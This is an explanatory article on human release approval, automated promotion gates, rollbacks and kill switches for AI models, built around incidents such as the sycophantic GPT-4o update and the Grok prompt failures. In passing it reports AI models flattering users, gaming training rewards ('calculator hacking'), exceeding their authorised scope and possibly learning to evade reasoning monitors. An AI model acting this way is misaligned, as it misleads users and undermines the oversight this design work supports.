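# Human release authority and kill switches for AI models that have passed automated tests

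## How a new model version is promoted, and where a person can stop it

Human release authority is the right of a named person or body to decide whether a new version of an artificial intelligence (AI) model goes into use. Developers test new versions largely with software. Where a person or body holds release authority, they must still approve a version that passes these tests, and they may refuse. A kill switch, used after that decision, stops a running model quickly without the cooperation of the model or of the job using it.

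Developers often face release decisions because they usually keep changing a model after it enters service. They retrain it on newer data, adjust its manner, or change the settings around it, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user types anything). A *candidate* is a new version of a model or its settings that is proposed for wider use. *Promotion* means moving a candidate to the next stage of use, for instance from testing to use by the developer's own staff, or from there to the public. Engineers call the work of building, testing, releasing and monitoring models machine-learning operations, or MLOps.

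Organisations vary widely in how much of this work they automate. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger et al., 2026), a framework based on the experience of Swedish companies and public agencies, grades organisations on a Microsoft scale. At level 0, people run scripts by hand, and releases are painful. At level 2, software handles the training, but people still make the releases. Releases become automatic at level 3, and at level 4 the system also retrains its models continuously.

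The ride-hailing company Uber largely automates the promotion of new models. *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes an early system of this kind, which Uber's engineers built as the number of models grew. By October 2025, according to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, the company had thousands of models in production, retrained many of them daily or weekly, and ran more than 20,000 training jobs a month, which is too many for a committee to review individually.

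### From checkpoint to full release

A candidate starts as a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public descriptions of what happens next at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models). OpenAI wrote it after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger.

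OpenAI combined several adjustments, each tested separately, into a single candidate model. It then ran offline evaluations, in which the candidate answered fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation with no real users present. It also ran safety evaluations. Those that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, while tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress. Experienced staff also spent much time talking to the candidate, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of users who had a different version. After seeing these results, people decided to launch the model.

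Teams can also use shadow testing to compare the candidate with the current version on live traffic. The candidate receives the same inputs as the model in service, and software logs its answers but never shows them to users. Uber used shadow testing in more than 75% of its critical online applications in 2025.

Between testing and public release, the developer's own staff and systems may use the candidate, a stage called *internal deployment*. A model in internal use can already do damage outside the company. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the model behind a recent intrusion was an internal one that the company had never placed on the market. Developers can also stop at this stage. In August 2026 OpenAI halted some internal activities with a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity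 risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a page on a US Congress member's website.

Developers usually release to the public in steps. In a *staged rollout*, as Uber describes it, a developer gives a new feature to a small portion of users, then to larger portions, until all the intended users have it. *Harbormaster* (2026), a design for a system that detects unusual ship movements, moves a candidate through 5, 25, 50 and 100% of traffic, and a failure at any step ends the promotion. Its reported gate results come from synthetic drills, so they don't show how well the method works in live use.

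A small first stage limits how many people a bad candidate can reach, but also how much the developer can learn. A failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 10,000. A fast rollout can also finish before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI started rolling out its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The problem with the model's behavior was not clear until Sunday, so nobody had grounds to halt the rollout while a halt could still have spared most users.

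### How an automated gate decides

An *automated gate* is a software check that blocks promotion unless the candidate meets set conditions. It needs a metric, a value to compare the measurement with, and a rule for acting on the result. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024; published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), a survey of 150 peer-reviewed and 48 other sources, describes the common method as comparing the candidate's performance with a fixed threshold or with a baseline model, which is often the version now in service.

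A gate that uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing a new build with its predecessor can pass a build that performs worse. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that requires, among other things, success on at least 80% of test tasks. Earlier versions of the assistant scored roughly 92 to 95%, so a new build could score twelve percentage points below its predecessor and still pass on that metric.

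A baseline catches a fall of that size, but it can miss a slow decline. *OmniPilot* (2026), a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on different processors, automatically promotes a refitted version if its error is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher than that of the version in use and it has at least as much training data. In one promotion cycle, the average error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, which was within the tolerance. But ten promotions that each added half a point of error would add five points in total, and every one would pass the comparison with the previous version. To guard against both sudden and gradual declines, a developer needs a fixed floor as well as a baseline.

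A baseline comparison is also of little use unless both versions are given the same test. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The paper's software compiles a set of simulated customer cases from the company's latest service rules and then freezes it, so that every candidate is tested on the same cases until the rules change. The software then compiles a new set, and scores from the old one can no longer be used for a controlled comparison.

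Test scores are also noisy. On 500 test items with a true pass rate of 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that a candidate is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of model training, asks for at least 500 test items and an improvement larger than the normal variation between runs. It also tells developers to write the thresholds down before the run. Someone who picks a threshold after seeing the scores can make almost any candidate pass.

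Most gates combine several metrics, and the rule has to specify whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. *Harbormaster* does not allow this. A candidate that is excellent at separating normal from abnormal ship movements still fails if its stated confidence is unreliable. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Failing some metrics blocks the release, failing others sends the case to a reviewer, and the rest appear in the report without affecting the decision. The gate never counts missing evidence as a pass.

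Maiorano's gate promotes a build that meets every threshold, rejects one that falls below 70% of any threshold, and holds anything in between for engineers to examine. The safety threshold is 95%, so the gate rejects a build outright only if it scores below 66.5% on safety. A build that failed three safety tests in ten would go to the engineers instead of being rejected. Whether that is sensible depends on who the engineers are and how carefully they examine the build. Over 38 test runs the gate rejected two builds, and Maiorano found that both would have gone through without the metric that checks whether answers cite their sources. This is one system, evaluated by its own author, but the finding illustrates that gates in general catch only the kinds of failure they measure.

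### The rule in pseudocode, with and without a person

A simple gate that draws on these designs fits in a few lines:

```
current   = the version now in use
candidate = the version proposed to replace it

if any required test result is missing:
    ESCALATE to a person
else if safety_pass_rate(candidate) < 95%:
    BLOCK
else if task_score(candidate) < task_score(current):
    BLOCK
else:
    PROMOTE
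```

As it stands, a candidate with complete and satisfactory results goes into use with no human involvement. To reserve the decision for a person, the developer replaces the final branch:

```
else if the named release authority has approved this exact candidate:
    PROMOTE
else:
    keep current in use
```

The added line ties the approval to one exact candidate, so nobody can approve a version on Monday and release a modified one on Tuesday under the same signature. It also requires explicit approval, so the current version stays if the approver is ill, undecided or unreachable. A developer could write the opposite rule, under which the candidate goes out unless somebody objects within a day. That rule also lets a person refuse, but the candidate would be released if nobody read the message in time. Engineers call the safer arrangement *fail-closed*, meaning that a fault in the control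 system stops the activity it controls.

Meituan's published rule is similar. A candidate replaces the deployed version only if its combined test score is at least as high, an online comparison confirms the result, and a person approves. Jiang and colleagues report that over five rounds of improvement under this rule, the share of conversations that inspectors judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Software ran the inspection and training in each round, but engineers still repaired faults outside the model, and a person approved each release. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general design from the company SuperAgentX AI, in which policy software returns a decision with a list of obligations that can include human approval.

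There is less research on the human line than on the lines above it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found designs for fail-closed promotion, as well as designs that require human approval only for higher-risk models. Fewer studies offered a concrete way to assign responsibility to people or fit their decisions into the release process, and few showed any of these mechanisms working long-term in production.

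### Veto, halt and kill switch

A person can step in at three points: before release, while the rollout is under way, and after the model is in general use.

Before release, a person can *veto* a candidate that passed the automated gates, which stops its promotion, or *override* a failed gate and promote the candidate anyway.

| | People approve | People refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate passed the gates** | Promotion | Veto |
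| **Candidate failed a gate** | Override | The block stands |

The pseudocode above includes a veto but no way to override a block. An override would need its own line before the BLOCK instructions. A mistaken veto delays a good model, while a mistaken override releases one that failed a test someone had considered important, so a developer can reasonably let one person veto a release but require more signatures for an override. Engineers who release a build that Maiorano's gate has held for narrowly missing a threshold are also overriding a block, even if the step is called triage.

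Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the offline evaluations looked good and the A/B test was favourable, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company considered withholding the update because of those impressions alone, but decided to launch it and later said this was the wrong decision.

During a staged rollout, a person can halt the release by freezing the new version at its current share of users or cutting that share to zero. Software often does this automatically. At Uber, the system returns to the last good version if error rates, response time or processor load breach set limits. These triggers are suited to technical faults, but they would probably miss a chatbot that has become too agreeable, since it would still answer as quickly and without system errors.

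Once the model is in general use, a person can stop it with a rollback or a kill switch. A *rollback* replaces the released version with an earlier one, which keeps the service running but requires the developer to have kept one that is still usable. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the change. A *kill switch* shuts the model down without replacing it, so it suits cases where no version should be running or where a day is too long to wait. In politics, the term can also mean the legal power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that was in committee in September 2026 according to The Next Web, would give the homeland security secretary that power after certain incidents. Such an order could be carried out only if someone had already built a mechanism for it.

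### Why frontier releases are less automatic

Retraining a recommendation model is routine enough for software to handle from start to finish. At frontier developers, people still make the final decision, at least for the launches the companies have described, partly because there are few updates to review. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, few enough for experts to spend days on each.

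The evidence also differs. A recommendation model predicts whether a user will click or scroll past, and the outcome is soon known, so software can score millions of these predictions by the next morning. A conversation has no comparable outcome to score against. Jiang and colleagues write that even in customer service, where the tasks are narrow and the rules explicit, no verifier can certify a whole conversation as correct.

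The hardest difference to handle is that a frontier candidate may be able to do things its predecessor could not. A recommendation model retrained on last week's clicks still does the same task, so it can fairly be compared with the previous version, but the previous version offers no baseline for a new and dangerous ability. OpenAI says it checks potentially frontier models for the capacity to cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tests can measure that capacity, but somebody has to judge how much of it is acceptable given the safeguards around the model, either case by case or in advance when setting the threshold.

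It is not publicly known how far the frontier laboratories automate promotion. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no numerical thresholds and does not identify who made the launch decision or which steps software carries out alone. The sections on accepting risk and allocating responsibility in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are more about who decides than about how much of the work is automated. There appear to be no public figures on how many candidates the gates reject, or on how often people veto a candidate that passed or approve one that failed.

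It is also unclear how small a change must be to skip the full process. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o rollout, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared the rollback. The new prompt altered the behaviour of a model that very many people were using, so it was itself a release candidate. OpenAI did not say what checks the prompt went through before going live.

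## Why passing automated tests may not be enough

An automated gate is cheaper and faster than a person, and it applies the same rule every time. Adding a human decision after it is worthwhile only if people stop enough of the bad models it lets through to make up for the good ones they delay. The best public evidence on this is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI released a faulty model despite having both automated tests and human testers.

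### The GPT-4o update, from training to withdrawal

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. The company kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tried them on some users, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

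The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. In the second of its two accounts, OpenAI wrote that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone. It believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

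The offline evaluations run before the launch looked good, and they included tests of the model's behaviour. None measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

It is less clear what the expert testers said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about the change in tone and style and some said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and that it created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI's account is right, the people deciding had only a vague unease to weigh against good numbers,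 whereas the newspaper's account would mean they had a description of the actual fault. In either case they launched the model, and OpenAI gives the positive signals from users as its reason.

Complaints started as soon as the rollout was complete. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the model. After the stopgap change to the system prompt, OpenAI began the 24-hour rollback on Monday. The service had 500 million weekly users, and those who received the update on the first day had it for around five days.

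The rollback did not remove the fault completely. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the expert testers or the decision to launch despite their doubts. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin" on his software blog, compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

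In that second account, OpenAI announced several changes to its launch process:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the evaluations it runs before deployment.
- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B results look good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes add an early phase with volunteer users.
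- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Under the second change, an objection like the testers' could have stopped the launch. OpenAI did not say whose objection would be enough or how strong it would have to be.

People noticed something that the metrics did not show, which is the best reason to have a human gate. But people also made the launch decision, and they followed the metrics, so a human signature at the end would have changed nothing. The case is also subject to selection bias, because it became public when the testers turned out to be right, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble.

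### Faults that no test measures

A test suite covers the failures that somebody thought of. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that developers can't list every possible failure of an AI system in advance, because these systems are sensitive to inputs that nobody anticipated. It recommends open-ended exploration alongside the fixed tests. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an account of software development with AI assistants, describes a project in which the developers added each gate after the failure it would have prevented. Users still found a defect that the automated controls had missed.

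Some of these faults were foreseeable, though. OpenAI had written down that its models should not be sycophantic but had no launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline, so Anthropic shipped the change on 16 April. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and reverted the prompt on 20 April. Automated tests could have caught the problem before release if Anthropic had run the broader set first.

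*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measured how much a better test can help, using programs that language models had repaired after a change to the software the programs relied on. A gate that ran the repaired programs on typical inputs released 41% of the wrong repairs. With one added input that tested the documented change, it released 6.5%. When a cheap commercial model wrote three such inputs from the release notes alone, the gate released 7%. However, a retrained chatbot comes with no comparable list of changes in its behaviour to show testers what to check.

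People are also unlikely to find rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A person testing by hand covers even fewer queries than an evaluation set. Software does better: Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

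Human reviewers therefore have an advantage over automated tests mostly in finding faults that appear in many conversations but that no metric measures, such as a change in manner. To find such a fault, someone has to use the candidate model, even when its test results are good. *AGO AI Quality Gate* and Maiorano both describe gates that send a candidate to human reviewers only if it did not pass cleanly. An update with GPT-4o's scores would have passed either gate without human review.

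### Tests weakened by training and selection

A test becomes less informative once a developer has trained or selected models to do well on it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward in training the GPT-4o update and as one of the metrics in its A/B tests. A good A/B result was therefore partly a sign that the training had achieved its aim, which made it weak evidence that the aim was right.

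Flattery also tends to do well in such tests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic model. A larger A/B test would not have corrected for this preference and would have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion.

Picking the version of a model that scores best on a test makes that score less reliable, even if no version was trained on the test. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions that all have a true pass rate of 90% and measures each on a different random set of 500 items. The highest score will typically be about 2.5 percentage points above the true rate through chance alone, so a developer who promotes that version is choosing mostly by luck. Retesting only that version on new items would remove most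 of this error without human judgement.

One remedy is to keep some checks out of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a guideline of this kind from September 2026. OpenAI recommends that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read it. Expert reviewers can also serve as a separate check, provided the developer has not used their opinions to train the model. This condition matters even though the reviewers are human, because the thumbs-up ratings were human judgements too.

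### Several checks with the same blind spot

Developers often use other language models to grade a candidate's answers, and they may take agreement among several such judges as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For *n* judges with average error correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

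```
n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)  =  10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)  ≈  3.5
```

Ten votes for a candidate carried about as much information as three and a half independent ones. More capable judges were more accurate, but their errors overlapped more. Three frontier models from different companies each judged 91 to 93% of cases correctly, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error nearly eight times as often as independent judges would.

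Two earlier papers, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The second also found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier judges (0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models). A developer may therefore gain less than it expects from adding a second judge made by another company. Using another type of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models were wrong on many of the same cases.

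An automated reviewer at the end of the process may provide no extra protection. In *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), language models reviewed the outputs of simulated scientific workflows before release. Each model approved all 44 of the invalid candidates it reviewed. Their decisions were right 84% of the time, the same as a rule that approved everything, because 84% of the candidates were valid. The reviewers were mostly small, compressed models, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

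None of these studies tested whether human reviewers make different errors from the models, though they plausibly do when they use the candidate model themselves. A person who only reads the automated judges' scores will repeat the judges' mistakes. How the developer combines the opinions also matters, because a different source of evidence is useful mainly when it can stop a release on its own. If OpenAI had put the GPT-4o launch to a vote between the offline tests, the A/B test and the expert testers, the testers would have lost two to one.

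### Trade-offs, and who answers for them

Sometimes tests measure everything that matters and still don't settle whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping the model within its authorised scope and avoiding laziness when it meets an obstacle. The model improved on its predecessors on laziness but fell slightly short of the required standard on scope. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Tests can show how often a model exceeds its instructions, but somebody has to decide how much of that to accept in return for a more persistent assistant.

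*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes making that decision before anyone sees the test results. The business owner, the model owner and the risk staff agree in advance on two thresholds for each metric. A candidate that meets every upper threshold can go into full use. One that falls between the two thresholds can be released only with restrictions or extra review. This builds the value judgement into the automated gate and protects it from people who already want to launch. It works less well for trade-offs that nobody anticipated when setting the thresholds.

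People can also misjudge a trade-off when they have good data. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Its tests had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, about five weeks later.

The remaining argument is that someone must be answerable for a release. Unlike an automated gate, a person can explain the decision to a regulator or an injured user, and can lose their job over it. Companies seem to accept this even when they automate heavily. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for product changes. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president,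 disputed the report and said that AI was not making the company's risk decisions.

Wanting someone to answer for each release is a good reason to name a person, but a weaker reason to have that person review every candidate model. The executive who approves the tests and thresholds could also answer for any model that passes them. A signature without a real review may make things worse, because it gives the impression that someone examined the model.

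### The case against a last human gate

Review takes time and can delay a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal deployment, and again before external use. It acknowledges that the company's new requirements, which also include safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, slow its releases, but it doesn't say how much of the delay comes from the reviews alone. The effects of review can also be hard to separate from those of other safety work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays at OpenAI that August, but these came from making its research systems more secure.

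Human reviewers may also catch little. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users reported the symptoms, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. It then tested two of its models on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The newer model did better than the human reviewers had, but this was one known bug, and Anthropic does not say how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code.

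Meta made a similar claim for its own automation. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* quotes the company as saying that language models were starting to exceed human performance in some policy areas. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for complex cases. The article includes no test results.

Automated tests are also getting closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI method that takes real, de-identified conversations with an earlier model and has the candidate model write the next reply. Software then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common the known kinds will be. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method had correctly predicted the direction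 of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did little better than chance, at 54% on the same categories.

The method still made one large error. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to reduce.

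If no one examines candidates that pass automated tests, users will usually be the first to find the faults those tests miss. Perhaps developers should have their experts improve the tests instead of reviewing each candidate, since a new test runs on every later candidate with little effort, whereas a reviewer has to notice the same fault again each time. But somebody must find a fault before anyone can write a test for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes using both automated evaluations, which keep up with frequent releases, and expert "deep dives" to check that the evaluations measure the right things.

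### When a review pays for itself

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 candidate models a year pass the automated tests and 2 of them have a serious hidden fault. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of the faulty models and wrongly hold back 5% of the sound ones.

```
faulty candidates stopped:   2 × 0.30 = 0.6 a year
sound candidates held:      98 × 0.05 = 4.9 a year
share of holds that are right:  0.6 / (0.6 + 4.9) ≈ 11%
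```

About eight out of nine holds are mistakes. That alone doesn't make the gate a bad investment, because a released fault may cost far more than a delay. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, the gate pays only if a released fault costs more than 4.9 / 0.6, or about 8, times as much as a wrongful delay. The bar moves with the catch rate:

| Share of faulty candidates caught | Faulty candidates stopped a year | Share of holds that are right | A released fault must cost more than |
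|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 2% | 49 delays |
| 10% | 0.2 | 4% | 25 delays |
| 30% | 0.6 | 11% | 8 delays |
| 60% | 1.2 | 20% | 4 delays |
| 90% | 1.8 | 27% | 3 delays |

Reviewers who catch only 5% of unsound candidates do no better than chance, because they also hold 5% of sound ones. Even when reviewers catch 90%, almost three in four of their holds are wrong, because sound candidates are so much more common. The two rates also tend to rise together, because a more cautious reviewer holds more candidates of both kinds. If the catch rate doubles from 30% to 60% but the rate of wrongful holds triples from 5% to 15%, the bar rises from 8 to about 12.

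The result depends just as much on how often faults get past the automated gate. If only 2 in 1,000 candidates are faulty, using the original reviewers is worthwhile only if a released fault does at least as much harm as about 83 wrongful delays. If 10 in 100 are faulty, that threshold falls to 1.5. Review time matters too. If each of the 100 reviews does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful delay, the threshold rises from 8 to about 25.

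No developer appears to publish how often its reviewers catch problems, and those who model human review tend to assume a rate. *READY or Not* (2026) shows how much that assumption can affect the results. The paper calculates how many of an AI agent's cases a company must send to people to reach a target reliability. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. The paper covers individual cases rather than releases, but a developer who guesses at its reviewers' accuracy faces the same problem.

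If reviewers catch around 30% of faults, human review is probably well worth the delay for a model that may have a dangerous new ability. Releasing such a model could cause harm that no rollback can undo. One fault could therefore do as much damage as hundreds of delays, so even a reviewer who catches one fault in ten would be worth having. Delaying a flagship model is also expensive, because it earns a great deal of money, but seldom expensive enough to outweigh the benefit of review.

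A change to the manner of a widely used chatbot probably meets that threshold too. If OpenAI had held the GPT-4o update for two more weeks, it would have had a slightly worse product during that time. Instead, it released the update, exposed a very large number of people to a model that validated their doubts and anger, and then publicly withdrew it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. They don't attribute these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, but the cases suggest how serious a fault in a chatbot's manner might be.

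The case for human review before each release is weak for a recommendation model that a company retrains every night. Faults are usually mild, measurements reveal them within a day, and software can then restore the previous version, which limits the harm.

Urgent repairs may also fall short, for a different reason. If attackers are already exploiting a weakness in the current model, each day of wrongful delay leaves users exposed, and the delay may do nearly as much harm as a fault in the repair.

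## Choosing which changes need human approval

The harm a change could do is only loosely related to its size. A company can retrain a recommendation model every night at little risk, while one new line in a chatbot's instructions can, within minutes, alter what millions of people read. Reviewers who look only at "major releases" will miss that line, as well as a model that does damage during testing and is never released.

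### Sorting changes by what they could do

A developer can sort changes by asking whether each one could give the model a new ability, let it act on something new, weaken a protection or alter its behaviour for many people at once. The table applies these questions to six common kinds of change. The last column contains suggestions, because the industry has no agreed standard.

| Change | What it could do | Suggested route |
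|---|---|---|
| New model | Bring abilities that no earlier version had | Human approval before internal use and again before public release |
| Further training | Shift the model's manner or judgement in every conversation | Human approval for a widely used general-purpose model; automated gate for a narrow model whose errors show up quickly |
| New tools or permissions | Let the model do things it could previously only describe | Human approval |
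| Safeguard change | Loosen a filter, a monitor or a limit on use | Human approval to loosen; automated gate to tighten, with a later check for wrongly blocked requests |
| System-prompt edit | Change behaviour for every user at once | Automated gate and staged rollout within agreed limits; human approval outside them |
| Routing change | Send requests to a model that nobody approved for that use | Automated check that the receiving model has approval for the use; human approval if it does not |

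Routing software selects which of several models answers a request. Changing this software doesn't alter the models, but it can send medical questions to a model that reviewers examined only as a programming assistant.

When a candidate fits several rows, the strictest route should apply. According to OpenAI safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). It therefore adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Reviewers of those models had a safeguard change to examine as well as new abilities.

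Permissions need particular care because they combine. Suppose that in March a developer lets an assistant read private documents, and in May lets it post to public websites. Either permission may be reasonable alone, but together they allow the assistant to publish a private document. Whoever approves the May change needs a list of everything the assistant can already do.

An engineer who wants to ship a change has a reason to call it small. Software can do the first sorting more reliably by checking whether the model's parameters, tools, permissions, filters or instructions differ from those of the approved version. Any change the software can't classify should go to a person.

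### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

In 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, twice produced racist or conspiratorial material that xAI traced to changes outside the model itself. According to The Decoder, somebody modified Grok's system prompt early on 14 May, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

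xAI had already required review for prompt edits, but an employee could evidently deploy a new prompt without it, so the software did not enforce the rule. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. After the May incident, it promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

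The July failure had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of Grok's account on X, the social network. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

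If that account is right, a review of new models would not have covered the update. Neither would the review of prompt edits that xAI promised in May to tighten, unless that review extended to code that can insert instructions. A better trigger would be any change to the complete text that reaches the model. Software can assemble that text before and after each update, whichever file an engineer edited, and send the update for review if the two versions differ.

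The upstream code may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an edit xAI had made to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Maginative reported that Musk also blamed the model, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The three explanations are compatible, since a model's behaviour depends on both its training and its instructions. Reviewers should therefore approve the model, prompt and surrounding code as a combination, and treat a change to any of them as a new candidate.

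### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software, which it calls a sensor, that runs deep inside Windows. New versions of the sensor contain code and go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike updates the sensor with Rapid Response Content, files that describe new kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

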